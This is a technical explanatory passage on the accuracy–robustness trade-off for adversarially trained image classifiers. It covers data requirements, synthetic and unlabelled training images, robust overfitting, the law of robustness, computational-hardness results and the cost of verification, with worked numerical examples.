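Pang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that one of the essential reasons for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is how the robust loss is usually defined. This loss compares the prediction at an altered input x′ with the label of the original input x, so it favours predictions that change less between x and x′ than the true label probabilities do. As a result, a classifier that returns the true probability of every label at every input generally does not minimise the loss, even though no classifier could make better predictions.

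An alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction at x′ with the true label probabilities at x′. It still takes the largest error within the radius, but a classifier that predicts the true probabilities has zero error everywhere. That classifier therefore minimises both the standard and the robust objective, so the trade-off disappears.

In the example with unequal classes, the best threshold under SCORE would be −0.69 at every radius, although an adversary with a radius of 0.5 could still make that classifier mislabel 20.8% of inputs. SCORE's definition is reasonable if the alteration changes what the input shows, because the prediction should then change too. It is less suitable if the alteration is a deception. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, unaltered inputs that look like an attacked positive input are mostly negative. The answer "negative" would therefore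 be acceptable under SCORE, even though it is what the adversary wanted. Like error under the true-label convention, error under SCORE is hard to measure on benchmarks.

### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris and colleagues keep the usual definition of robust error. They prove that the most robust boundary lies within a distance of order ε or √ε of the Bayes boundary, depending on whether the Bayes boundary is smooth or has corners.

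When the perturbation radius ε is small, a classifier's robust error is roughly its standard error plus ε times the length of its boundary, weighted by the density of data along it. The most robust classifier therefore tends to have a shorter boundary than the most accurate one, or a boundary that runs through regions with less data. In the example with unequal classes, moving the threshold from −0.69 to −1.39 reduces the density of inputs at the boundary from 0.15 to 0.09.

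Morris and colleagues explain the √ε using a region with a sharp corner. Rounding off the corner over a length r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers robust error by about ε · r. It also assigns the less likely label to an area proportional to r². In that area, one label is more likely than the other by an amount proportional to r, so standard error rises by about r³. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε. The boundary then moves by about √ε at the corner, but standard error rises only in proportion to ε^1.5.

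Distance and accuracy are thus different quantities. The theorem is about distance, and the loss of accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries and how clearly one label is favoured there. Close to a Bayes boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so mislabelling inputs there costs little. With a smooth boundary, the strip between the boundaries has a width proportional to ε, and the advantage of the better label inside it is also at most proportional to ε. Within any bounded region, the loss of standard accuracy therefore shrinks in proportion to ε² or faster as the radius falls. The example with unequal classes follows this pattern:

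| Radius | Shift of the best threshold | Standard accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.01 points |
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.04 points |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.5 points |

The theorem gives no percentage for any particular dataset because its constants depend on the unknown data distribution. The proof's main argument also works only below a critical radius, which shrinks as the number of input values grows. For larger radii, the proof uses a constant so large that the permitted distance spans the whole region, which makes the guarantee trivial. Nobody knows whether 8/255 is below the critical radius for photographs.

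Most of the data can also lie within a short distance of the most accurate classifier's boundary. Tsipras and colleagues' bound of δ · p/(1 − p) holds for all classifiers, so more flexible classifiers cannot avoid the conflict, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one between linear classifiers and suggest that they can. The two theorems are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues' strong feature takes only two values, so it lacks the continuous density that Morris and colleagues assume. Adding a little continuous noise to that feature would not remove the conflict. With 10,000 weak features, more than 99% of inputs would still lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.06 of the most accurate classifier's boundary, and an adversary with that radius could push nearly all of them across it.

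## Why robust accuracy takes more training data

The trade-offs in the previous section would remain even with unlimited training data. A finite training set that is large enough for high standard accuracy may be far too small for high robust accuracy, even when the same classifier is best on both measures.

### One example against √d examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d coordinates. Each coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean yμᵢ and standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The vector of means μ has length √d, so a typical μᵢ has size 1, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). The learner does not know μ and estimates it by multiplying each of n training inputs by its label and averaging:

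w = (1/n) Σ yⱼxⱼ

The classifier then labels a new input by the sign of w · x. With a single training example, its standard error is almost always below 1%. Reaching a robust error of 1% against ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, provided ε is at most ¼ and not tiny.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give both errors of a linear classifier in this model as formulas:

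standard error = Φ( −(μ · w) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

robust error = Φ( −(μ · w − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The formulas for the two errors differ only in the term ε‖w‖₁, which is the most an adversary can shift the weighted sum.

Suppose there are a million coordinates, every μᵢ is 1, σ is 20 and ε is 0.25. After one example, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 20, so 48% of the weights have the wrong sign. This hardly matters on an unaltered input, because the correct parts of the weights contribute about 1,000,000 to the sum, while the noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 400,000. The noise would have to exceed 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction to flip the sum's sign, which happens 0.6% of the time.

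An adversary's changes do not cancel. The average weight has an absolute value of 16, so they add up to 0.25 · 16 · 1,000,000 = 4,000,000, four times the correct contribution. Averaging more examples makes the weights less noisy and the adversary less powerful:

| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 16 | below 0.01% | 57% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 17% |
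| 25 | below 0.01% | 1.6% |
| 30 | below 0.01% | 0.06% |

A classifier built from the exact μ would have practically zero standard error and robust error, so this model has no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The classifier trained on one example is fragile only because it had too little training data.

With n training examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n, so the number of examples needed to keep the adversary's total below the correct contribution is proportional to ε²σ². The largest σ that still allows learning from one example grows like d^(1/4), where d is the number of coordinates. At that σ and a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows like √d, so a hundred times as many coordinates require ten times as many examples.

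Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every learning method, including nonlinear ones. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%. In the proof, μ is itself random, and z is the best estimate of μ from the training examples. Given those examples, a new positive input is distributed as z plus noise, and a new negative input as −z plus noise. With few examples, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε, so the adversary can subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, which makes the two classes indistinguishable.

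The factor of log d makes this bound much weaker at moderate sizes. With the example's values of d, σ and ε, the bound implies a robust error of at least 29% after one training example but gives no useful limit after two. The remaining rows of the table therefore show only how averaging performs, and a better method might need fewer examples.

### How far the result carries over to images

The need for extra data also depends on the distribution. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either −1 or +1 and matches the pattern for the example's class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a nonlinear classifier can first round each coordinate to −1 or +1, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One training example is then enough for both standard and robust accuracy.

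MNIST resembles this second model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels, their networks needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The paper's main image experiments used random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under a PGD attack took considerably more training images than reaching the same standard accuracy. The clearest case was SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Its standard accuracy levelled off while accuracy under attack was still rising.

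An adversarially trained network correctly labeled nearly all of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%. The network therefore had enough capacity to be robust on the training images, but that robustness did not carry over to new ones. The experiment does not show that √d is the right rate for photographs, whose coordinates are neither independent nor normally distributed.

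### When correct extra examples raise standard error

Schmidt and colleagues' model explains low robust accuracy but not why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that a shortage of data can also cause this drop in standard accuracy, even if every altered training example has the correct label.

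They studied linear regression, where the task is to predict a number, and assumed that some linear function predicts it perfectly. When several functions fit the training data, the learner picks the one with the smallest weights. In a version of their three-dimensional example, the correct output is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), which are wrong for x₁ but correctly zero for x₂.

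Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on x₁ has improved, but x₂ now has a weight it should not have. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, and they are uncorrelated with mean zero, the average squared error on new inputs is

before: 1² · 1 = 1

after: 0.5² · 1 + 0.5² · 10 = 2.75

Adding a correct example has almost tripled the error. The learner favors small weights, so it divides the new effect equally between x₁ and x₂, even though mistakes about x₂ add ten times as much to the error. A third example, (1, 0, 0) with output 1, would determine all the weights and reduce the error to zero. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in general, the extra examples cannot raise standard error if the training inputs and their altered versions together span every direction.

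On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. They suggest it would disappear with infinite data, but they are extrapolating from at most 50,000 images. The extrapolation also relies on the assumptions that an imperceptible change never alters the correct label and that some classifier is both accurate and robust. If the conflicts described in the previous section occur, the gap would stop shrinking before reaching zero.

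### Unlabelled images

Much of the extra data needed for robust accuracy can be unlabelled. In the Gaussian example, the classifier trained on one example is right 99.4% of the time on unaltered inputs. It can label 30 new inputs itself, and averaging these self-labelled examples gives a classifier almost as robust as one trained on 30 correctly labelled examples. Carmon and colleagues proved that in this model, the number of inputs needed for robust accuracy grows with √d, but the number of labels needed for high standard accuracy is still enough.

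In their practical method, robust self-training, an ordinary network learns from the labelled images and then labels a large unlabelled collection. A new network then trains robustly on both sets. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. For SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 existing training images, which allowed a comparison with the true labels.

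| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training images | Standard accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50,000 labelled, 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

On SVHN, the extra unlabelled images raised accuracy under attack by 10.7 points, and adding their true labels raised it by only another 0.4. On CIFAR-10, unlabelled images also raised the accuracy certified by randomized smoothing from 58.6% to 63.8% for perturbations of up to 2/255.

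The extra CIFAR-10 images also raised the robust network's standard accuracy. They helped an ordinary network slightly too, raising its standard accuracy from about 96.0% to 96.4%. The gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary networks trained on the same images therefore fell from about 11 points to 6.7, but most of it remained.

For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its standard error. They leave open whether enough unlabelled data would also remove the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy for neural networks.

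Adding more images brings diminishing returns. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, the first 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of all 500,000. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. One difficulty is that the further a search goes through a general collection, the fewer images it finds that belong to the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

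### Synthetic images

Researchers can use an image generator instead of searching for relevant photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. Earlier researchers had done the same with an older diffusion model. The table compares results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

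| Generated images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million, older generator | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| 100 million, older generator | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million, newer generator | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 50 million, newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two networks trained with 1 million generated images used the same batch size and number of passes through the data. The newer generator raised accuracy under attack by 1.8 points and standard accuracy by 3.4 points, although Wang and colleagues describe the two generators' images as visually indistinguishable. It also produces images of a requested class, so no separate classifier has to label them, which may account for part of the gain. The effect of increasing from 1 million to 50 million images is harder to interpret because the larger run also trained five times as long. Random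 variation between runs is comparatively small, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points under attack across five repetitions with a smaller network.

These gains required no new photographs, since the generator was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. The generator must therefore extract information about how images vary that adversarial training on the photographs alone misses. Generated data helps less when real data is plentiful. On SVHN, 50 million generated images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.83% to 64.01%, but 1 million from the older generator had already raised it to 61.09%.

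Bartoldson and colleagues trained their leaderboard-leading network on 300 million different synthetic images, but their scaling law predicts that more images alone would never remove all error under attack.

Ordinary pretraining on a large dataset does not seem to be an adequate substitute for robust training on more images. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained an ImageNet-pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. The model reached 85.04% standard accuracy but only 43.60% under a 20-step PGD attack. The comparison with the networks above is loose because the architecture and training method both differ. They propose updating only about 5% of a network's parameters and treat the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy as unsolved.

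### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, researchers usually train for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling, or at least not to rise much, even after the network fits every training image. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, error on attacked test images rises while error on attacked training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting.

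In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at epoch 100. Robust test error, measured with a PGD attack, fell to 43.2% shortly afterwards and then rose to 51.4%. Standard test error fell slightly over the same period, so someone tracking only standard accuracy would have had no reason to stop training.

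| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Robust error, best point | Robust error, end | Standard error, best robust point | Standard error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, boundary error rose from 29.3% to 38.0%, which more than accounts for the increase in robust error. On ImageNet, standard error rose too, but the results fluctuated heavily between epochs.

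The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. When training a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop. The chosen network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point in training. Smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and common ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping. Only combining early stopping with unlabelled images was clearly better, with a robust error of 40.2%. Wang and colleagues report that images from their newer generator eliminate robust overfitting.

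Overfitting in the baseline can make extra data look more helpful than it is. Raghunathan and colleagues compared robust self-training, which reached 58.5% accuracy under attack, with the 45.8% published by Mądry and colleagues, a difference of 12.7 points. But Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with the same basic method as the baseline and no extra data, by choosing the checkpoint that scored best on the test set. Most of the 12.7 points may therefore reflect an overfitted baseline. Carmon and colleagues' gain of 7.1 points is more reliable because their baseline, TRADES, had already benefited from early stopping. It is also close to the 6.5 points that Rice and colleagues gained from unlabelled images.

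### Wrong labels in the training data

Some training images are mislabelled, and networks can memorise the wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) presents theoretical models and experiments in which this memorisation leaves standard accuracy high but makes the classifier much more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The paper also shows mislabelled images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the problem is not confined to artificial data.

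A classifier that memorises wrong labels can become less robust with more training data. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always "positive", but 1% of 1,000 training examples are labelled "negative". The classifier memorises these ten wrong labels by predicting "negative" in a tiny interval around each example. If each interval is a millionth wide, standard error is only 0.001%, but an adversary that can move an input by up to 0.01 can reach one of the intervals from about 18% of inputs. With 10,000 training examples and the same rate of wrong labels, the classifier memorises 100 wrong labels and the share rises to about 87%.

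Such tiny regions would do little harm on CIFAR-10, because Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that no test image lies within 8/255 of a training image with a different label, even a mislabelled one. A memorised label can endanger test images only if the network extends it well beyond the training image. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that a learning algorithm's bias toward certain functions can make the effect of wrong labels much stronger. In its experiments, human labelling mistakes did less harm than the same number of random ones. The paper also cites earlier evidence that adversarial training does not memorise wrong labels in the way ordinary training does, so label noise explains the fragility of ordinary networks better than it explains the remaining errors of robust ones.

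Adversarial training can also introduce wrong labels, because it gives each altered image the label of the original. In the earlier example of two equally common, normally distributed classes, an input at 0.5 is positive with probability 73%. An attack with a radius of 0.5 can move it to 0, where both labels are equally likely. Something similar can happen with photographs, as when an altered horse looked like a dog in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. A network that memorises such labels may fit its training set better while becoming less robust on new images. This could plausibly contribute to robust overfitting, but Rice and colleagues' experiments do not test it.

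The harm from memorising wrong labels is separate from the Bayes error. In the calculation above, the correct label is always "positive", so both the Bayes error and the adversarial Bayes error are zero. Correcting the ten labels, or not fitting them, would remove the vulnerability. Now suppose that 1% of test labels are also wrong, at random. The lowest possible expected error is then 1%, with or without an attack, and a classifier that always answers "positive" achieves it in both cases. The classifier that memorised its training labels also has a standard error of about 1%, but its robust error is about 19% with 1,000 training examples and 87% with 10,000, and only 1 percentage point of the error in each case is unavoidable.

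## Why robust accuracy takes larger models and more computation

More training data can produce a robust classifier only if the family of classifiers being searched contains one and the training method can find it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, suggested that current families may be too simple to contain one. The trade-off between standard and robust accuracy would then come from the simplicity of the classifiers, whereas in Tsipras and colleagues' example it comes from the data.

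### Problems where simple classifiers cannot be robust

Nakkiran's first example is similar to Schmidt and colleagues' model in which each coordinate is −1 or +1. Each coordinate independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to 0.5, and linear classifiers count as the simple ones.

With 40,000 coordinates and equal weights, the sum for a positive input averages 800, with a standard deviation of 200. It has the wrong sign only if it falls more than four standard deviations below its average, which happens 0.003% of the time. But the adversary can shift the sum by 20,000, which is enough to flip its sign for practically every input.

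Other weights do not solve the problem. Under attack, a linear classifier is right only if more than three quarters of its total weight is on coordinates that match the label. On average at most 51% of the weight is, so by Markov's inequality this happens for at most 0.51/0.75, or 68%, of inputs. Every linear classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 32%. For sums in which every weight is 0 or 1, Nakkiran also proved that

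robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive constant γ. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error approaches 100%. A slightly more complex classifier avoids the conflict by rounding each coordinate before adding, as in Schmidt and colleagues' model, and both its errors are 0.003%.

Rounding adds little complexity, but Nakkiran's second example requires a vastly more complex classifier. Suppose an input contains 100 bits, and a function g assigns each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings a label of 0 or 1 at random. The input also contains an extra number, 0.1 if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise. Without an adversary, a classifier that reads the extra number is never wrong. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 can erase that number, and the classifier then has to compute g from the bits. Because g is random, this takes something like a table of 10³⁰ entries, and any much faster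 classifier does little better than guessing.

Nakkiran acknowledges that natural data are unlikely to contain such a function. In a more realistic version, only networks above a certain size can compute the function. Small networks would then show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that larger networks could avoid.

### When the best classifier in the family is out of reach

A learner that must choose its classifier from a given family may fail to learn a robust one, even if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved this for a family with a VC dimension of 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which a family can give every possible combination of labels. If it is finite and there is enough data, the classifier with the lowest training error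 has close to the best standard accuracy in the family.

Their construction starts with 300 positive inputs whose balls do not overlap. Each classifier in the family labels every point positive except 100 flaws, one in each of the balls around 100 of the inputs. No two classifiers share a flaw. The data come from only 200 of the 300 inputs, and one classifier has all its flaws around the other 100, so it is perfectly robust.

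A learner who sees 100 examples can rule out classifiers with flaws near those examples. The classifier it chooses still has 100 flaws near inputs the learner has not seen, and on average at least half of these inputs belong to the data. The expected robust error is therefore at least 25%. More examples would help with this family, but Montasser and colleagues combined such families, one for each sample size, into a single family for which no amount of data is enough.

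A learner that is allowed to choose a classifier outside the family can succeed easily in this example. Because no two classifiers in the family share a flaw, a majority vote of any three is right everywhere. Montasser and colleagues proved that some learner of this kind works for every family with a finite VC dimension, but the number of examples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with that dimension.

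In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) reduced this to linear growth. The method trains many classifiers robustly on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. For some families with VC dimension v, any method built on such training runs needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 of them, however much data there is. With v = 10, that is 2,047 runs, whereas three are enough for optimal learning without an adversary. For many natural families the number is far smaller, and for linear classifiers it is proportional to v. The theory assumes that each run finds the lowest possible robust training error, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

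### The law of robustness

Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters, one for each equation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of input values. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of ℓ2 change in its input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a function with p parameters satisfies

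Lipschitz constant ≥ (g/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise level, the average squared error of the best possible prediction, and g is σ² minus the function's training error.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are randomly chosen to be +1 or −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits all n labels with probability only about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L².

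About nd parameters are also enough. If the inputs are well separated, a function can have a small bump around each of the n training inputs, with a height equal to that input's label. Specifying the bumps takes n(d + 1) numbers, because each input has d coordinates and one label.

The law rests on four assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, so σ² is above zero.
- The function's training error is below σ², so it has memorised some of the noise.
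- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions are nearly constant on them. Normal distributions and spheres have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The parameters are limited in size, and the function changes gradually with them.

Without noise, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly. The law also doesn't apply to a network that stops training when its training error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke see Rice and colleagues' success with early stopping as support for this.

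The factor of d depends on isoperimetry. For arbitrary bounded inputs, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound proportional to √(n/p), which requires no more parameters than ordinary fitting. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers an intermediate case, in which extreme inputs are more common than isoperimetry allows. In that case, the original bound holds as long as p is at most a modest multiple of n. For larger networks the guarantee weakens to about n√d/p, so it no longer rules out a smooth fit with n√d parameters.

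### The law applied to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million, compared with the 50,000 parameters needed to fit the labels at all. The networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study have between 6 million and 316 million parameters, a range that includes this estimate. The overlap is weak evidence that the law explains why robust networks are large, because the estimate changes greatly with its inputs. Each row below the first changes one input.

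| Case | Parameters required |
|---|---|
| Random labels, Lipschitz constant of 1 | 154 million |
| 0.5% of labels wrong, in a two-class version | 3 million |
| Images that vary in only 40 dimensions | 2 million |
| Only smooth enough for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | 200,000 |
| 300 million synthetic images | 920 billion |

The second row follows from the noise level. With labels of −1 and +1, an error rate of 0.5% gives a σ² of about 0.02, and the number of parameters needed for a perfect fit shrinks in proportion to σ². The third row uses an estimate of the dimension of ImageNet photographs that Bubeck and Sellke cite.

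The fourth row accounts for how small the benchmark's perturbations are. The law assumes inputs with a typical length of 1, while CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 14 after subtracting the average image. A radius of 0.5 is therefore 0.036 on the law's scale. If a classifier's score is at least 1 on the correct side of zero, a Lipschitz constant of 28 is small enough to keep it there under perturbations of that size. The required number of parameters then falls by a factor of 28².

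Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was trained on 300 million images and had far fewer than 920 billion parameters. This does not contradict the law, which applies only to networks that fit their training labels with error below the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data highly speculative. They estimated that a robust classifier for MNIST needs 1 million to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times the size of the robust networks of the time.

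### Smoothness is not the same as robustness

A smooth function is robust wherever its score is far from zero. If the score is at least 1 on the correct side of zero and the Lipschitz constant is 2, no input perturbation with ℓ2 norm below 0.5 can change the predicted label.

The converse is false, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere, including places no input can reach. Suppose two classes lie far apart, and a classifier jumps from −1 to +1 in the middle of the gap. This classifier has perfect robust accuracy despite an infinite Lipschitz constant. The law also concerns training error and ℓ2 distance, while the main benchmarks measure accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection between training error, smoothness and robust error on new inputs as an open problem.

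A large number of parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which are networks that train only their last layer. In their setting, these models are not robust at any size.

### How much larger networks help in practice

The scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR-10 networks estimates the effect of size more directly. Going from 6 million to 316 million parameters reduces the law's network-size term from 0.158 to 0.061, which corresponds to a gain of about 7 percentage points in accuracy under attack. By the same formula, an infinitely large network would gain only another 4 or 5 points without more or better data.

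For a fixed amount of training computation, a smaller network can be more robust than a larger one. Bartoldson and colleagues used as much computation as the previous record holder but balanced network size and amount of data better. Their network was a third of the size and about 1 percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack. With good synthetic images, they found that the best network size grows with computation to the power 0.56, and the best number of images to the power 0.43. With ten times the computation, the best network should therefore be about 3.6 times as large and trained on about 2.7 times as many images.

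### Problems where no efficient method finds the robust classifier

Even if a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, finding it could take too long. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) first showed that data is often not the main obstacle. If the data come from one of N possible distributions, each with a robust classifier, exhaustive search can find a good one using a number of examples proportional to log N.

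They then constructed a task that a linear classifier can learn easily without an adversary, but that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn robustly. Such an algorithm learns through queries that return approximate averages over the data, such as the average gradient of a loss, rather than from individual examples. Most standard training methods fit this description. The number of queries needed to learn this task robustly grows exponentially with the dimension, even though a modest number of examples contains enough information. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions, but it does not cover methods outside the statistical-query model, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

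Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to all efficient algorithms by assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. In one class, each input is a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random string into a longer one that looks random. In the other, each input is a 1 followed by a truly random string. Reading the first bit gives perfect standard accuracy. If an adversary sets that bit to 0, the classifier has to tell pseudorandom strings from random ones. Anyone with the generator's secret key can do this, so an efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it from examples would mean breaking the generator.

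Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that this robust classifier is efficient only if the adversary changes a small, fixed number of bits. They used error-correcting codes to build a task whose efficient robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. Their proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Another of their constructions assumes that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations with small random errors in the answers, is hard.

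Degwekar and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification yielded cryptography, so they suggest that natural tasks may have efficient robust learning methods that nobody has found yet. The converse uses a strong definition of hardness, in which a single efficient adversary defeats every efficiently learned classifier, so image classification could still be hard in a weaker sense.

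### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The assumptions about LWE and factoring face more direct challenges. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) discusses an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure, whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Generic LWE, which Degwekar and colleagues assume is hard, apparently remains unbroken.

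*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for generic LWE that runs on ordinary computers. For a secret of length n and certain parameter ranges, it takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), which is less than exponential but still grows faster than any polynomial. The result therefore does not refute the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), ChatGPT, prompted by Nigel Smart, derives another subexponential attack, also far from polynomial, from a theorem in the preprints on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

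The status of factoring is less clear. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use but have not named the algorithms. The US National Security Agency still allows RSA, which depends on factoring, during the move to newer systems, so there is no public sign that ordinary computers can factor large numbers efficiently, though a large quantum computer could.

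The result based on one-way functions is the safest of the cryptographic results, because it assumes only that some one-way function exists. No such function can exist if P equals NP, but whether P equals NP is still unknown.

### The cost of attacks and proofs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per training step as standard training. Each attack step runs the network forwards and then backwards to find the gradient for the pixels, but not for the parameters. Larger networks and datasets increase the computation further, and the group's best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

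Proving robustness adds a different computational burden. Most verifiers work on networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But if 50 ReLUs could be either on or off within the ball, there are up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Verifiers divide the problem into cases and discard many at once, but known exact methods still take exponential time in the worst case. Because exact verification is NP-complete, no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven, is true, then every exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

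Using more computation to get tighter bounds during training does not necessarily help either. De Palma notes that the loosest bounds, from interval bound propagation, have produced better certified networks than tighter ones. This is probably because training follows the gradient of the bound. Interval bounds change relatively smoothly as the parameters change, while tighter bounds can change abruptly and are harder to optimise. Researchers therefore usually train with interval bounds, which take less computation, and run the more computationally demanding verifier only on the finished network.
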